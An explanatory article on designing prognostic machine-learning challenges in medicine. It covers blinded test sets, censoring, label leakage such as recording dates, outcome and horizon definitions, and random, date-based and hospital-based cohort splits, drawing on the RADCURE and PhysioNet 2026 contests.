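# Designing a prognostic machine-learning challenge: blinded test sets, pre-specified cohort splits and participant resources

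## What a prognostic challenge is and which errors it is meant to prevent

A prognostic challenge is a competition in which teams build models to predict what will happen to patients, and organisers who hold the true outcomes score the predictions. A prognostic model is a formula or computer program that uses what a clinic knows about a patient on a given day to estimate the risk of a later event, such as death within two years or a diagnosis of dementia within six. Doctors have long estimated such risks from a few facts, chiefly age and how far a disease has spread. Machine learning, in which a program derives the formula from the records of past patients, lets researchers add scans, heart tracings and overnight sleep recordings.

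Doctors and patients use these estimates to choose treatments. A doctor may offer a milder treatment to someone whose risk looks low, and a patient may turn down a harsh one. If a model's reported accuracy is higher than its true accuracy, some of those decisions will be wrong. Very often, only the people who built the model have measured its accuracy. In a challenge, the organisers measure it instead.

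### One patient's record

An invented patient record helps explain the vocabulary. A hospital diagnosed Patient 417, a 61-year-old woman, with throat cancer on 12 March 2012. Her file holds her age and sex, the tumour stage, a CT scan taken before treatment and the radiation dose she received. It also holds the date of her death, 9 November 2013.

She belongs to a cohort, a group of patients whom researchers choose by stated rules and follow over time. Hers might be everyone with head or neck cancer whom the hospital treated with radiotherapy between 2005 and 2017. Her index date, the day from which the prediction and follow-up both start, is the day of her diagnosis. The prediction horizon is the period after the index date within which the outcome must occur to count. With a two-year horizon, Patient 417's period ends on 12 March 2014, so her death at twenty months counts. If she had died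 in May 2014, she would have been counted as a survivor.

Suppose instead that she moved to another city, and her last recorded clinic visit was on 30 January 2013. Nobody at the hospital knows whether she was still alive in March 2014. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that follow-up ended before anyone saw the outcome. Her record shows only that she survived at least ten and a half months. Calling her a survivor would be a guess. Dropping her could also bias the results, since patients who stop attending may be sicker or healthier than those who stay.

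A challenge can use Patient 417's record in one of three ways. If she is in the training set, teams receive her full record, including the date of death, and use it to build their models. If she is in the validation set, her outcome is hidden from the teams. The organisers compare each model's prediction for her with what happened and, while the contest is still running, give the team a single score for all the validation patients together. If she is in the test set, her outcome is also hidden, and the organisers use it only for the final ranking. Outcome blinding means keeping the test patients' outcomes from everyone who builds or chooses a model. Organisers can still release other data about those patients, such as age and scans.

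These words cause confusion outside a challenge, because medical papers often use "validation" for the final test of a finished model, and many teams use "test set" for any patients they set aside themselves. PhysioNet, a free online archive of physiological recordings that runs a yearly challenge, told its 2025 entrants not to write about a "local test set". In its contest, the only test set is the one on which the organisers ran the final code.

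### Why a team's own test flatters its model

A team that tests its own model tends to overstate its performance, usually without dishonesty. Four errors cause most of the overstatement: fitting the model to the test data, leakage, relying on results that hold only for one period or hospital, and choosing measures or winners after seeing the results.

Fitting the test data means letting the test patients influence how a model is built or chosen. It is a kind of overfitting, in which a model learns patterns that do not recur in new patients. For example, if three women of the same age with tumours of the same size all happened to die, a flexible model might treat that coincidence as a rule. Most researchers know not to test a model on the patients it was trained on, but it is easier to make the mistake of trying many models on a set of held-out patients and reporting the best result.

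A team that tests many models on the same patients and reports the best score can make a worthless model look useful. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Suppose a team tests 20 models that assign risks at random, independently of one another, on 100 set-aside patients, 20 of whom died. Each model's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √((d + s + 1) / (12 × d × s)), where d is the number of deaths and s the number of survivors, which is a little over 0.07 here. The best of the 20 scores is on average nearly 1.9 standard deviations above 0.5, so the team can expect to report about 0.64 for a model that predicts nothing. With 750 patients and 105 deaths, the same search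 would yield about 0.56. Adding test patients reduces the error, but removing it requires a test that the team cannot repeat.

Leakage is information in the data that reveals the outcome but would not be available, or would not have the same meaning, in real use. If Patient 417's file contains a hospice referral from October 2013, a model that reads it will predict her death very well, but it will be no use on the day of diagnosis, before the referral exists. Real cases are harder to spot. In the 2026 PhysioNet Challenge, participants predict which patients will be diagnosed with cognitive impairment one to six years after a night in a sleep laboratory. A patient counts as free of impairment only after six years without the diagnosis, while a single diagnosis within the window counts as a case, so the recording date and the length of follow-up give clues to the outcome.

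Bao and Chatterjee, in *Hierarchical Multimodal Sleep Representation Learning for Cross-Site Cognitive Impairment Prediction*, measured how much those hints improved their model's score. They used an age-conditioned AUROC, which compares only patients within two years of age of each other. Adding the recording date and the follow-up information raised the score from 0.730 to 0.803 in tests across the training hospitals. They caution against treating this part of the model as a biomarker, since it partly captures whether an outcome could have been observed. They still kept it in the model, and their team came first among 513 scored entries on the hidden validation hospital. Hiding the outcomes does not by itself keep such clues out of a contest, so the organisers have to look for them in the data and in the definition of the outcome.

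Some results are obtained properly but hold only for one period or one hospital. Patient 417's hospital has its own scanners and mix of referrals, and in 2012 it used the treatments available then. A model can learn these characteristics along with those of the disease. Bao had seen a similar gap in performance earlier in the year. In Bao's *Transfer Learning for Multimodal Polysomnography-Based Cognitive Impairment Screening*, a model reached an AUROC of 0.870 on a random fifth of the available patients but 0.655 on the organisers' leaderboard.

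Ehrlich, Bäcker and colleagues report a similar gap in *Predicting Future Cognitive Impairment Using Whole-Night Sleep-Derived Outcomes*. Their elaborate model of the raw sleep signals got an age-conditioned AUROC of 0.804 on a random quarter of the training patients, but 0.612 at the hidden hospital. They then retrained it, each time leaving out one of the three training hospitals and testing on that one. Their own estimate dropped to 0.634, and the score at the hidden hospital was 0.569. Testing on a left-out hospital did not produce a better model, but it reduced the error in the estimate from 0.19 to less than 0.07. Most of the original overestimate therefore probably came from testing in the same hospitals that had supplied the training patients.

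Ehrlich and colleagues' simplest model, a regression on 49 variables such as age and the share of the night spent in each stage of sleep, scored only 0.662 on their own random split. On data from the hidden hospital it scored 0.703, the highest of any model they tried. If they had used the random split to choose their entry, they would have picked a model that did worse at the hidden hospital.

The last error is to choose the measure, or the winner, after seeing the results. Patient 417 died at twenty months, so she counts as a death at a two-year horizon but as a survivor at eighteen months. A team that can choose the horizon afterwards can pick the one at which its model does better. It can also report only the group of patients in which its method did well, or tune that method far more thoroughly than its rivals.

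Organisers have the same freedom unless they fix the ranking metric in advance. In the 2020 RADCURE challenge on head and neck cancer, the entry that came second of twelve by AUROC would have come ninth by the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient who died earlier had the higher predicted risk. These ranks are calculated from the scores for every entry in *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* (Kazmierski, Welch and colleagues, 2023). The winner led on both measures, but organisers cannot count on that when they write the rules.

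### Earlier challenges

PhysioNet's challenge series began in 2000. Roger Mark and George Moody, the local hosts of that year's Computing in Cardiology conference, wanted to use their new website to speed up work on an unsolved clinical problem. They chose detecting sleep apnea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep) from the electrocardiogram, and more than a dozen teams took part, according to the history in Computing in Cardiology's *Detection of Chagas Disease from ECG*. This was a diagnostic task, since the answer already existed when the recording was made. The format, in which organizers publish the answers for a "learning set" and teams work out the rest, suited prognosis just as well. Several later challenges were prognostic, including predicting death in intensive care in 2012 and recovery from coma after cardiac arrest in 2023.

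Cancer researchers took up the format on a larger scale in 2012 with the Sage Bionetworks–DREAM Breast Cancer Prognosis Challenge, a collaboration between Sage Bionetworks, a group that promotes open research data, and DREAM, a series of open biomedical contests. Lee, Arida and Donovan (2017), in *The application of crowdsourcing approaches to cancer research*, count 354 registered participants from more than 35 countries, who worked from July to October on data from 1,981 breast cancer samples. The organisers addressed the errors of self-testing by fixing the performance criteria beforehand, having participants share their code, and keeping a blinded data set for the end. Margolin, Bilal and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Analysis of Challenge-Driven Improvements in Molecular Prognostic Models for Breast Cancer*, stress that all entrants used the same platform to access the data and had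 the same blinded evaluation.

Entrants soon beat the baseline model, a simple model that organisers supply for comparison, but Lee and colleagues describe the improvement as modest. The pilot, *Improving Breast Cancer Survival Analysis through Competition-Based Multidimensional Modeling*, provided better evidence for the format because models kept very similar scores across several independent evaluations. This consistency matters because a ranking that changed with every new set of patients would be of little use.

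In the 2015 Prostate Cancer DREAM Challenge, teams predicted survival time for men whose prostate cancer had spread and kept growing despite hormone treatment. Laajala, Guinney and Costello (2017), in *Community mining of open clinical trial data*, describe how the organisers cleaned and pooled data from the comparator arms of four phase III trials, the groups against which each trial had measured its new treatment. Fifty teams submitted predictions, and more than half did significantly better than an existing benchmark model.

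### RADCURE and PhysioNet 2026

RADCURE is a collection of medical records and scans from patients with head and neck cancer at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. Participants in the RADCURE challenge used data from 2,552 of these patients, all treated with radiotherapy, to predict who would die within two years. The organisers wanted to test whether measurements that a computer extracts from CT scans add anything to the facts in the medical record. The challenge ran from 14 April to 31 July 2020, and entry was limited to people within the University Health Network, the hospital group that includes Princess Margaret. Four teams registered and submitted twelve models in total, with a limit of three per team. They trained their models on 1,802 patients and submitted predictions for the other 750, who were diagnosed after 22 December 2013 and whose outcomes only the organisers held.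 The winning model combined ordinary clinical facts with tumour volume and reached an AUROC of 0.823. None of the deep-learning models that used the scan images did as well, even with the clinical facts added. Because so few teams took part, all from one institution, this result does not rule out a better way of using the scans, and Kazmierski and colleagues list the restricted entry among the study's limitations.

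The 2026 PhysioNet Challenge is much larger and open to outsiders. PhysioNet's *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies* describes the data as polysomnograms, overnight recordings of signals such as brain activity, breathing and heart rhythm, from five US institutions: Beth Israel Deaconess, Emory, Kaiser Permanente, Massachusetts General Brigham and Stanford. Three sites supply the training set, a fourth the validation set and the fifth the test set, so no team can train on patients from the site used for the ranking. Bao and Chatterjee count 6,600 patients in the training set, 498 of whom were later diagnosed with cognitive impairment. Teams submit their code, and the organisers use it to train and run the models.

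The 2026 contest had a trial phase from February to April and an official phase from June to late August. The entry that ranked first of 246 in the trial phase, with an AUROC of 0.817, was the patient's age divided by 100. Nejedly, Jurak and Plesinger, in *The Age is a Strong Baseline*, had built it without using the sleep recordings. The PhysioNet Challenge organisers (2026), in *Launching the official phase of the PhysioNet Challenge 2026*, then announced new measures that take age into account, along with revised patient criteria, a revised time window and updated data sets, before they scored any official entry. Making the same changes in September, after the final entries were in, would have meant choosing the measure after seeing the results.

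## Defining the outcome, the time horizon and who is eligible

Organisers begin by deciding which patients the models will make predictions for, what counts as the outcome and by when it must happen. PhysioNet revised all three between the two phases of its 2026 contest. Blinding the test set does not protect against mistakes in these definitions, because organisers label the test patients by the same rule as the training patients, and a model that exploits a flaw in the rule will score well on both.

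### The index date and what is known on it

The index date should be a day on which someone could run the model. Patient 417's index date is the day of her diagnosis, but her file includes a CT scan and a radiation dose that did not exist then. A model that uses them can run only when her treatment plan is ready, perhaps a month later.

RADCURE has the same mismatch. Its organisers sorted patients by date of diagnosis, but Kazmierski and colleagues list inputs that include the radiotherapy planning scan, the radiation dose and whether the patient had systemic therapy (drugs, such as chemotherapy, that act on the whole body). Anyone who died before the planning scan is missing from the cohort. If follow-up starts at diagnosis, every remaining patient is certain to survive the first few weeks, which makes the disease look slightly less deadly than it is.

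Organisers should also state whether the dose column contains the prescribed or the delivered dose. Doctors know the prescribed dose before treatment starts, but they know the delivered dose only when it ends, and a low value may mean that the patient died or became too ill to continue. A model given delivered doses would therefore be using part of the outcome as an input.

In PhysioNet's 2026 contest, the index date is the night of the sleep study, and the organisers shared only the first study for patients who had several. Even so, one input, body mass index, may have been measured after that date, because PhysioNet took it from measurements made "around the time of the sleep study". A weight from the following week would do no harm, but one from the following year might, if patients lose weight as they become ill.

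An input must also exist for the test patients. PhysioNet supplied automated notes on each night for all patients, but sleep technicians' notes for the training set only. In *Fusion of Age-Residualized Engineered Sleep Features with Raw EEG*, Cha, Choi and Cho left out the technicians' notes so that their model would have the same inputs in training and in use.

### The outcome and its source

Death is an easy outcome to define. RADCURE counts death from any cause, so nobody has to judge whether the cancer was responsible. But a fatal heart attack then counts as much as a fatal tumour, so a model may score well partly by detecting general frailty.

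Cognitive impairment has no clear date of onset. PhysioNet identifies it from the standard diagnostic codes (ICD codes) in patients' records for mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease and dementia. A code shows that a doctor recorded a diagnosis, but the disease may have begun years earlier, and someone who rarely sees a doctor may never get a code. When a participant asked in February why the scoring ignored the time to onset, PhysioNet (2026) replied that the time of diagnosis is "a noisy measurement of onset".

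Under the official-phase rule that Cha and colleagues describe, a patient is positive if they have at least two qualifying diagnoses at least a week apart and the first diagnosis comes one to six years after the sleep study. A patient is negative if they have no qualifying diagnosis at any time and at least six years of clinical encounters after the study. The organisers do not score patients who meet neither definition.

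Requiring a second diagnosis guards against codes entered by mistake or while a doctor was still investigating. It also excludes patients with a single code, who probably include many of the doubtful cases, so the patients who remain are likely to be easier to tell apart than those in an ordinary clinic.

Patients must also be free of the outcome on the index date. Someone who receives a dementia diagnosis two months after a sleep study was almost certainly impaired on the night, so a model that picks her out is detecting existing disease rather than predicting it. PhysioNet's first training file contained such patients. In April, a participant, Buchakchiyskiy (2026, *Different dataset versions exist on Kaggle*), asked the organisers why one version of the file had 780 recordings and a later one had 622. They answered that they had removed patients who had a diagnosis at the time of the study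 or shortly afterwards, which cut the file by a fifth. They did this before scoring any entries, but Buchakchiyskiy had found no announcement of the change and noticed it only because a teammate's model was doing far better.

### Choosing a horizon, and whether to predict timing

A longer horizon gives more cases to learn from, but more patients leave before the organisers can observe the outcome. In RADCURE, 878 of the 2,552 patients had died by the time the records closed. Only 426 of them died within two years of the start of follow-up, so the other 452 count as survivors at a two-year horizon.

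Kazmierski and colleagues chose a yes/no outcome, survival at two years, because other studies often use it and many standard machine-learning methods can handle it. This outcome discards the time of death, so a death in the third week counts the same as one in the twenty-third month, and a patient who dies at twenty-five months counts the same as one who is alive ten years later.

The alternative is to predict the time to the event, which makes better use of censored patients. If Patient 417 had moved away after ten and a half months, a time-to-event analysis could still compare her with everyone who died in the first ten months, because she outlived them. She could not be compared with patients who died after she left.

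Time-to-event analysis needs reliable dates, though, which is a problem for a disease that doctors may notice years late. It must also account for competing risks, which are events that make the outcome impossible. If a patient dies of a heart attack three years after her sleep study, treating her as lost to follow-up wrongly assumes that she could still be diagnosed with dementia.

Organisers can score a yes/no outcome and still give participants survival times for training, as RADCURE did. The winning team used these times in multitask logistic regression, which divides follow-up into intervals, estimates the chance of death in each and derives the two-year risk from the resulting survival curve. Two of the twelve entries used only the medical record. The one trained on survival times reached an AUROC of 0.798, and the one trained on the yes/no outcome reached 0.779. The confidence intervals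 overlap so much that the difference is weak evidence that either approach is better.

### How follow-up rules bias a cohort

RADCURE included only patients who had at least two years of follow-up or had died before then. It therefore excluded patients who were alive at last contact but whose follow-up ended before two years.

Suppose 1,000 patients enter a cohort and 150 die within two years. Of the 850 survivors, 170 move away or stop attending before the two years are up. If the organisers drop those 170, the data will show 150 deaths among 830 patients, a death rate of 18% instead of the true 15%. A model trained on these patients will tend to overstate everyone's risk.

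The AUROC may still be right if the lost survivors resemble the others. If they do not, it can be too high or too low. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 patients are over 60 and account for 125 of the deaths. A model that labels everyone over 60 high-risk has an AUROC of 0.70 in the full cohort. If all 170 lost patients are younger survivors, perhaps because they felt well and saw no reason to come back, the same model has an AUROC of 0.64. If they are all older survivors, its AUROC is 0.77.

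RADCURE's losses were about this size. The organisers started with 4,130 patients who had received radiotherapy. They removed 290 whose cancer was not of the squamous-cell type or had no known primary site, and 623 who lacked a suitable planning scan or an outline of the tumour. From the remaining 3,217, they removed 665 who had under two years of follow-up and had not died, which left 2,552 patients for the challenge.

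Among those 2,552, the two-year death rate was 16.7%. Including the 665 dropped patients, the rate would be 13.2% if all of them lived for two years and 33.9% if all of them died, though neither extreme is likely. If patients left for reasons unrelated to their health, the true rate lies between 13.2% and 16.7%, because the dropped patients had already survived part of the two years. It could be above 16.7% if many of them left because they were dying, for example to enter a hospice elsewhere.

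Kazmierski and colleagues did not correct their yes/no measures for censoring because, they said, nobody in the data had less than two years of follow-up. That was true of the patients they scored only because the eligibility rule had already excluded anyone censored before two years, which introduced bias through the choice of patients instead of the scoring.

The last year of the cohort also matters, and the paper gives it as both 2017 and 2018. Follow-up ran to April 2020. If the cohort ended in 2017, every patient could have completed two years, and the 665 are patients the hospital lost touch with. If it ran through 2018, a patient diagnosed that summer could not have completed two years by April 2020 and could be included only if they had died. RADCURE can have had at most a few such patients. The same asymmetry affected the scores much more in the 2026 PhysioNet data.

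Organisers sometimes deliberately change the share of positive cases. Zhang (2026), in *Questions about EEG channel labels and demographics label distribution*, counted 311 positives among 622 patients in PhysioNet's earlier training file and 84 among 1,103 in the later one, and asked which to trust. PhysioNet had artificially balanced the earlier file to keep it small. Participants need to know this because a model trained on the balanced file will give probabilities that are far too high for a hospital where about one patient in thirteen is positive.

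### The recording date in PhysioNet 2026

Under PhysioNet's label rule, a patient can be labelled positive as little as a year and a week after the recording, but negative only after six years. Suppose a hospital's records end in December 2024. A patient recorded in June 2021 may already have the two diagnoses needed for a positive label. If she is healthy, the rule excludes her, because six years have not passed.

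Ten invented patients show the effect. All are 70 years old, so comparing only people of similar age makes no difference. Five had their sleep study in June 2012 and five in June 2021, and the two groups fare equally well.

| Patient | Sleep study | First of two diagnoses | Years of records after the study | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | June 2012 | September 2013 | 12.5 | Positive |
| B | June 2012 | December 2014 | 12.5 | Positive |
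| C, D, E | June 2012 | None | 12.5 | Negative |
| F | June 2021 | September 2022 | 3.5 | Positive |
| G | June 2021 | December 2023 | 3.5 | Positive |
| H, I, J | June 2021 | None | 3.5 | Excluded |

Two in five patients develop the disease in each group. After the exclusions, four of the seven remaining patients are positive, including both from 2021 (F and G). Suppose a model assigns higher risks to later recordings and uses no other information. There are twelve pairs of a positive and a negative patient. F and G rank above C, D and E in six of them, which count one point each. A and B tie with C, D and E in the other six, which count half a point each. The AUROC is therefore 9/12, or 0.75, even though the recording date is unrelated to the disease.

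The organisers provided the most obvious clues, the date of the last visit and the length of follow-up, only with the training set. But every patient's file also had a field called CreationTime, which showed when the database record was created, and PhysioNet did not restrict that field to the training set. To protect privacy, the organisers had shifted each patient's dates by up to a year in either direction. This blurs the boundary between old and recent recordings, but a recording from 2021 can still be distinguished from one made in 2012.

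Bao and Chatterjee built the rule into their model. For each training hospital, they found the date by which 99% of patients had made their last visit, which roughly marks the end of the records. From this they calculated a score for whether a recording was old enough to have six years of follow-up. They added that score, the recording date and a summary of the night's sleep to the output of their sleep model. The two date-related terms produced nearly all of the improvement in their tests across hospitals, and the sleep summary added only 0.001.

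The effect varied between hospitals. The table combines their scores with the numbers of positive patients from Cha and colleagues.

| Training hospital | Patients | Share positive | Age-conditioned AUROC, sleep model only | With dates and sleep summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I0002 | 319 | 16.3% | 0.761 | 0.918 |
| I0006 | 1,142 | 9.8% | 0.752 | 0.784 |
| S0001 | 5,139 | 6.5% | 0.669 | 0.711 |

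I0002 had the largest gain and the highest share of positive patients. In the trial phase, the organisers had asked for one year less follow-up there because its records covered fewer years. Short records would explain both figures, since fewer healthy patients reach six years and the date is then more informative about the label. This explanation is likely but unproven, because I0002 had only 52 positive patients and there is no account of how they differ from those elsewhere.

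Bao and Chatterjee caution that this part of the model is not a biomarker. They argue that using it elsewhere carries limited risk, because the adjustment falls to zero when the fields are missing and the sleep model works without it. They do not report a score at the hidden hospital with the dates removed, so readers cannot tell how much of their first-place score came from the dates.

A second entrant also found the CreationTime field. In *Site-Aware Stacking for Cross-Center Cognitive Risk Modeling From Overnight Polysomnography*, Xu designed a model with predictors derived from it and scored 0.748 on the hidden validation hospital. The program could fall back on a simpler version if it ran out of time, and the organisers did not return the fitted model, so it is unclear whether the dates contributed to that score. Xu warns that the field may reflect the history of the cohort and recommends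 testing the model without it before using it at a new hospital.

The recording date would not help to rank patients in a clinic, because those who come for a sleep study in the same week all have nearly the same date. It could still do harm by raising everyone's predicted risk, because recent recordings in the training data tended to belong to positive patients.

The label rule also treats deaths differently depending on whether a diagnosis came first. A patient who dies four years after her sleep study without a diagnosis is excluded, but one who receives her diagnoses in year two and dies in year four is positive. All the negative patients therefore survived for six years, while some of the positive ones did not. Signs of heart or lung disease in the sleep recording could then help a model for the wrong reason, by identifying patients who were unlikely to live long enough to be labelled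 negative.

### Remedies and their costs

Organisers can give both classes the same opportunity for follow-up by admitting only patients whose sleep study took place more than six years before their hospital's records end, whatever happened afterwards. In the invented cohort, this leaves A to E. Two of the five are positive, which matches the true rate, and the recording date no longer helps to predict the outcome. However, the rule excludes F and G, who make up half the positive patients. A similar loss could be serious in a training set with only 498 positive patients. The remaining recordings are also older and may come from equipment that hospitals no longer use. A shorter horizon would keep some recent recordings but miss later diagnoses.

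The cut-off has to depend on the calendar, not on how long each patient kept attending. If organisers required six years of visits from positive patients too, they would lose everyone who was diagnosed and then died, and keep the milder cases. However, a calendar rule does not correct for people who leave early. If C had moved away in 2015, she would still be excluded, while A could have moved away that year and remained positive.

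Weighting for censoring addresses those departures by counting a patient with a known outcome for more if similar patients often left before their outcomes could be seen. In the cohort of 1,000, the organisers observed 680 of the 850 survivors, so each would count as 850/680, or 1.25 patients. The weighted death rate is then 150 out of 1,000, the correct 15%. In practice the organisers would have to estimate the weights, and would also weight the deaths, since some patients leave before they die.

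Weighting works only if patients who left the study resemble those who stayed and had the same recorded characteristics. If the sickest patients tend to leave and the data don't capture how sick they were, healthier patients will represent them in the weighted score. Large weights also make a score less stable because it depends heavily on a few patients.

Weighting does not remove the recording-date leak either. Among the ten invented patients, it would count C, D and E twice each to make up for H, I and J. This restores the correct rate of four in ten, but the 2021 group still contains no negative patients, and the recording date still has an AUROC of 0.75.

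Scoring the time to diagnosis works better here because it brings H, I and J back into the comparison. Each is known to have gone three and a half years without a diagnosis, longer than A, B, F or G. The date now ranks as many pairs wrongly as rightly, giving a C-index of 0.5. However, the organisers would have to accept diagnosis dates they regard as noisy and decide how to treat deaths.

Withholding the dates takes little effort, but it is easy to do incompletely. Bao and Chatterjee note that their program could read a missing timestamp from the header of the signal file. Even with clean headers, the signals may reveal when a hospital made a recording, because hospitals replace their machines. *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database* (2026), a benchmark on another sleep database, describes a related problem in which a model can succeed by recognising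 the person or the equipment instead of the disorder. Withholding the dates also prevents participants from checking whether their model relies on date information.

A calendar cut-off, with weights to account for people who leave early, is therefore the better first step, and organisers can also withhold the dates. They can check for the problem by testing a model that uses only the recording date. If it scores well above 0.5 among patients of similar age, they should find out why before releasing the data.

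### When a prediction brings about the outcome

Doctors' own predictions sometimes help cause an outcome, even when the organisers observe it correctly. Reyna, Amorim and colleagues describe this problem in *Predicting Neurological Recovery from Coma after Cardiac Arrest*, their paper on the 2023 PhysioNet Challenge. Teams used recordings of brain activity to predict recovery in more than 1,000 patients at seven American and European hospitals. When doctors expect a poor recovery, they typically withdraw life support and the patient dies. Yet some patients with a poor prognosis recover well, which suggests that a few of those who died might have recovered.

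Suppose 100 comatose patients have the same worrying pattern of brain activity, and 20 of them would recover if treatment continued. Their doctors believe the pattern is almost hopeless and withdraw treatment from 80, without knowing who would have recovered. Four of the remaining 20 recover. The recorded rate of poor outcomes is therefore 96%, but it would have been 80% if all 100 had stayed on treatment. A model that learns the higher rate will look accurate on a hidden test set from the same hospitals, and at any other hospital where doctors share the belief. Doctors who trusted the model would have even more reason to withdraw treatment.

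Leaving out everyone whose support was withdrawn does not solve this, because the patients who remain are those who seemed more likely to recover. Organisers can at least record when and why support ended, and compare hospitals where doctors wait different lengths of time before withdrawing it. Where nearly all doctors withdraw support early in response to the same sign, the data cannot show what would have happened if they had waited.

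Cancer treatment raises a milder form of the problem. Doctors choose the radiation dose and decide whether to give chemotherapy partly based on how well they expect a patient to do, and RADCURE's models received both treatment decisions as inputs. Such a model can estimate how patients like Patient 417 fared under the treatment their doctors chose. A low predicted risk might mean that her cancer is mild or that intensive treatment works well against it. In the second case, her doctor would be wrong to treat her less intensively because of the prediction.

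## Splitting the cohort by date, hospital or trial

Once organisers have a cohort and a labelling rule, they decide which patients the teams will train on and which to hold back for testing. This split determines what a good score means. A model that ranks patients well in a random sample from one hospital may fail at the same hospital two years later or at a hospital in another city.

| Split | How organisers make it | Use it resembles | What stays untested |
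|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw the test patients by lot from the whole cohort | More patients from the same hospitals and the same years | Later years and other hospitals |
| By date | Train on index dates up to a fixed day and test on later ones | Building a model today and using it at the same hospital from tomorrow | Other hospitals |
| By hospital | Hold back every patient from one or more hospitals | Sending a finished model to a hospital that supplied no training data | Hospitals unlike the ones held back |
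| By trial | Hold back every patient from one clinical trial | Using the model on people who join the next trial | Patients who would not qualify for a trial or would not join one |

A random split tests a model on patients from the same period as its training patients, whereas in practice a new model will be used only on future patients. Because the training and test sets are alike in everything but the individual patients, the test can reveal that a model has fitted the quirks of its training patients, but not that it depends on a scanner the hospital is about to replace. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leakage, makes the general point that an evaluation is meaningful only if the split matches the model's intended task.

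*Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* (2025) cites guidance that calls randomly splitting one dataset an inefficient way to test a model, and places testing on later patients somewhere between internal and external validation. A random split is inefficient because the patients set aside for testing are not used to train the model. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, can detect overfitting while still using every patient for training. In a contest, a random split is also useful because organisers can withhold the test patients' outcomes, which prevents teams from tuning their models to them.

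### Random and date-based scores compared

A random split does not always give a higher score than a split by date. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs*, Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard (2026) used records from a children's intensive care unit in Zurich to train eight models to predict four changes in antibiotic treatment over the next 24 hours. They tested the models once on a random fifth of the patients and once on the latest fifth. The averages below are calculated from their scores for each model, and the counts of positive days from their reported rates.

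| Change in treatment | Positive patient-days in the later test set | Mean AUROC, random split | Mean AUROC, date-based split | Models that scored lower by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from intravenous to oral drug | about 35 | 0.790 | 0.741 | 7 of 8 |
| Switch to a narrower antibiotic | about 186 | 0.905 | 0.921 | 0 of 8 |
| Stopping treatment | about 203 | 0.689 | 0.684 | 4 of 8 |
| Short course | about 665 | 0.767 | 0.750 | 8 of 8 |

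The largest fall, for the switch to oral drugs, is based on only about 35 positive days, so chance could explain much of it. The smaller fall for short courses is better evidence of a real difference, because it is based on far more positive days and appears in every model. For the switch to a narrower antibiotic, every model did slightly better on the later patients, though most of the average gain came from one unstable neural network.

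*Machine Learning–Based Survival Prediction Models for Young Patients With Gastric Cancer* (2026) reports higher scores from a random split of patients from 2013 to 2015 than from training on the first two years and testing on the third. The mix of cancer stages was different in 2015, and the paper treats this as a weakness of the year-based split. But a hospital that adopted the model at the end of 2014 would have used it on 2015 patients, whatever their stages, so the lower scores are a better guide to how well the model would have performed.

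*A multidomain early warning model for 12-month adverse outcomes in older adults* (2026) reports nearly equal scores for the random split (0.826) and for later patients (0.819). The later group had only 172 people, about 36 of whom had the outcome, which is too few to rule out a modest drop in the score.

A change of hospital can affect a model's performance more than the passage of time. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.878 on the internal test set, 0.900 on patients from 2017 to 2019 and 0.896 on patients from 2020 to 2022, but 0.809 at other hospitals. An older model also scored higher in the later years, so those patients were probably easier to rank. Anyone who had seen only the date-based results would have expected the model to perform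 well at other hospitals.

### RADCURE's cut date

In *A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer*, Kazmierski, Welch and colleagues (2021) split RADCURE by date of diagnosis to "simulate a prospective validation", meaning a test on patients who arrive after the model is built. The training set contained the 1,802 patients diagnosed up to 22 December 2013, and the test set contained the 750 diagnosed later. The two groups differed in several ways.

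| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested for HPV | 57% | 34% |
| HPV-positive, as a share of all patients | 28% | 44% |
| HPV-positive, as a share of those tested | 66% | 66% |
| Cancer of the oropharynx | 43% | 53% |
| Received chemotherapy | 40% | 48% |
| Dead within two years | 18% | 14% |
| Dead at any time before the records closed | 41% | 19% |

HPV, the human papillomavirus, causes many cancers of the oropharynx (the part of the throat behind the mouth), and patients with these cancers tend to live longer. The positive share of those tested stayed at 66%, so the large rise in recorded HPV-positive cases came from more testing. The change in testing affects any model that treats "not tested" as a category of its own, as the organisers' baseline models did, because the mix of patients in that category changes over time. In the early years, an untested patient may have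 been seen before the test was routine. Later, doctors were more likely to have had a reason for not testing, such as a tumour in a part of the throat where HPV is rare.

The fall in deaths at any time, from 41% to 19%, is mostly due to shorter follow-up. The records closed in April 2020, so a patient diagnosed in early 2006 could be followed for about fourteen years, and one diagnosed in early 2016 for about four. This difference does not affect deaths within two years, because the organisers included only patients who had died or had completed two years of follow-up.

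That two-year rate still fell from 17.9% to 13.7%, and a difference this large would arise in fewer than one in a hundred random splits. The test set's larger share of oropharynx cancers cannot explain all of it. In the most extreme case, if no patient with oropharynx cancer had died within two years, all 323 early deaths in the training set would belong to the 1,025 patients with other cancers, a rate of 31.5%. These other cancers made up 46.8% of the test set, so at the same rate 14.7% of the test patients would have died, still above 13.7%. Something else must have contributed, perhaps better treatment, milder disease within each group or chance. The eligibility rule may also have contributed, but the organisers excluded 665 patients with short follow-up before they split the cohort, so the counts do not show which period lost more.

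The shorter follow-up also affects RADCURE's secondary task, in which teams could submit a lifetime risk of death that the organisers scored with the C-index. In the training set, 44% of the deaths came within two years. In the test set, 73% did, because only 38 of the 647 two-year survivors had died by the time the records closed. A good score for lifetime risk on the test set is therefore mainly evidence of how well a model predicts early deaths.

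The published dates for the split conflict. Kazmierski and colleagues give 22 December 2013 as the cut-off in their 2023 paper, but the methods section also gives 2005–2015 as the training period and 2016–2018 as the test period. The patient counts fit the 2013 date better. With that date, the training set has about 200 patients a year and the test set about 190, if the cohort ended in 2017. With the other dates, the rate jumps from about 160 a year to at least 250. Organisers can prevent this confusion by publishing a list of the anonymous patient IDs in each set.

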